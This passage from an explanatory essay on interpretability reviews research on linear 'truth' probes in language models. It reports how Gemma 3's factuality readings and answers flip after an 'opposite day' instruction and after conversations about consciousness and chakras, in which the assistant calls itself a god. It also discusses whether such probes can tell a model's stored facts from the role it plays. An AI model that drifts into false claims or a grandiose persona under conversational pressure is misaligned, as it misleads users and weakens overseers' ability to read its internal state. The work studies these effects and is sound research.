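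Marks and Tegmark had more success with a linear probe and cleaner data. They trained on city statements together with their negations, which cancels the effect of association, and their probes transferred better to other subjects. *Truth is Universal*, a response to the negation failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added $\theta$ to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and asked the model to label them. Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They measured

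$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

which is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements as confidently as true ones. The direction from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85 in Llama-2-13B and 0.81 in the 70B model.

That is not strong evidence, because a direction can change a model's verdict without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from text with no factual content, half of which ended in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. It scored 0.70 and 0.68, although it was often a poor classifier of truth. They also acknowledge that simple statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

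### Readings that flip during a conversation

All these statements appeared alone or after a few examples. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies statements that come after a conversation. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, mainly used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open chat model from Google.

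They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the right answer. For each question they ran the model once with "Yes" already filled in as its reply and once with "No", and saved the activation at that word. A linear classifier then learned to tell factual replies from non-factual ones. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the classifier's score for reply $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the factual reply and $a^-$ the other one. The margin is

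$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

If the question is whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2 instead. A context that shifts all scores by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. Because the margin is a sum, a few large reversals can outweigh many questions whose scores don't change.

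#### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first trained the classifier on questions with no preceding text, and it cleanly separated factual from false replies to new questions. They then added a short exchange before the questions, in which a user declares that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples of wrong answers. The classifier's margin between factual and false replies shrank after the instruction and turned negative over the next two exchanges. The model's own accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction for ethical and unethical answers flipped in the same way.

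The classifier had probably learned which reply the model was supposed to give, which is nearly always the factual one unless the model gets a special instruction. So for the remaining experiments, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, with the factual replies still labelled factual. Marks and Tegmark used the same remedy for negation.

#### Two conversations

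Next, the researchers tested this more robust direction on two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, an assistant discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers inserted the text as if Gemma had written it, then asked questions at various points.

| Questions | Context | Correct answers | Margin |
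|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Conversation about consciousness | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| General facts | Conversation about chakras | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| The model's consciousness | None | 86.4% | Positive |
| The model's consciousness | Conversation about consciousness | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | Conversation about chakras | 0% | Negative |

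The model's answers and activations both stayed nearly stable for general facts, but both flipped for questions about the topic of the conversation. The effect appeared at the first layers where the classifier could detect factuality, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted through the later layers.

However, accuracy on generic questions about what the model is, such as whether it is a large language model, fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the conversation about chakras. The model had described itself as a god in that conversation, so these questions were no longer off topic.

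#### What changes the effect

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation using Gemma's own replies and got similar results. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched depending on whose turn it was.

Explicitly fictional conversations had much less effect. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant wrote one about a civilization inside the sun, readings about the story's subject barely changed. They changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model that shared the tested model's name and became conscious.

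Near the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers also added an exchange in which the user asks the assistant to review its replies and the assistant criticizes them. The readings moved back towards the facts but didn't recover completely. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts fell, but the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a smaller margin doesn't always come with worse answers.

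The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed weaker flips, and the 4-billion one showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result but was too inaccurate on the conversation topics for a fair test. The main experiments use only a few conversations, so we can't tell how often this happens in ordinary use.

### What a flipped reading could mean

One interpretation is that the model's belief changed. The answers changed along with the readings, and the change extended to questions that the conversation hadn't literally answered, as we would expect from a system that updates on its context. But this interpretation doesn't fit the debate well, because the supposed belief reversed with every message, and we would expect a belief to be more stable.

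Lampinen and colleagues prefer a different account, in which the model plays whichever character the conversation has set up, and its activations represent what is factual for that character. This explains why the readings change with the speaker in the debate, why someone else's script has as much effect as the model's own replies, and why a story that the assistant only narrates has less. It also explains why the readings partly recover once the assistant plays a critic.

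The probe may have measured something other than factuality. Training on opposite-day examples rules out a direction that tracks the reply the user asked for, but the direction could still track, for example, what the speaker would sincerely assert. On opposite day, the speaker gives wrong answers without meaning them, so this direction would still mark the factual replies. In the chakras conversation, the speaker appears to mean what it says, so the direction would flip. A probe that found this direction would pass every test that Lampinen and colleagues used to select theirs.

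This possibility overlaps with the role account. If the direction represents what the current speaker sincerely believes, the model can play a role without changing what it has stored about the world, and the label "factual" is wrong. A direction that tracked the model's own stored facts, if one exists, might not have moved.

The experiments don't show which of these accounts is right, partly because the classifier reads the activation after the reply is already in place. Lampinen and colleagues point out that they therefore can't easily verify whether the representation plays a causal role. They also steered the model with a different direction, taken from the token just before the reply. With no preceding conversation, this made the model answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation it had the opposite effect, though in the consciousness conversation its effect stayed much the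 same throughout. An edit tested only on short prompts may therefore have a different effect in a long one.

### What this implies for a capital

None of the conversations in this study was about capitals, so any conclusion about "The capital of France is" has to be inferred from the general facts, the closest comparison. After a long conversation about chakras, Gemma 3 27B should still complete the prompt with "Paris", and a factuality probe should still score "Paris" higher than "Lyon".

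The result would probably change if the capital became the topic. The probe's output might well flip in a role-play where the assistant is an official in a France governed from Lyon. The shift should be smaller if the same material were presented as a clearly fictional story, even if the model correctly answers "Lyon" to a question about the story.

Model size makes this prediction less certain. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were less likely to repeat a false capital given in the prompt, but the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the 27-billion-parameter model adapted to the conversation more than the smaller ones did. The results are hard to compare directly because Yu and colleagues gave base models a single false sentence, while Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations with chat models. Ortu and colleagues mention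 earlier work suggesting that the tendency to favor facts learned in training may rise with model size and then fall.

An experiment could test whether the conversation about Lyon changes what the model recalls or only the role it plays. During that conversation, the experimenter would apply Hernandez and colleagues' linear map to the vector at "France" and the factuality probe to the reply. If the map still gives "Paris" while the probe favours "Lyon", the model has kept the fact and is representing what its character would assert. If the map also gives "Lyon", the conversation has changed the recall itself.
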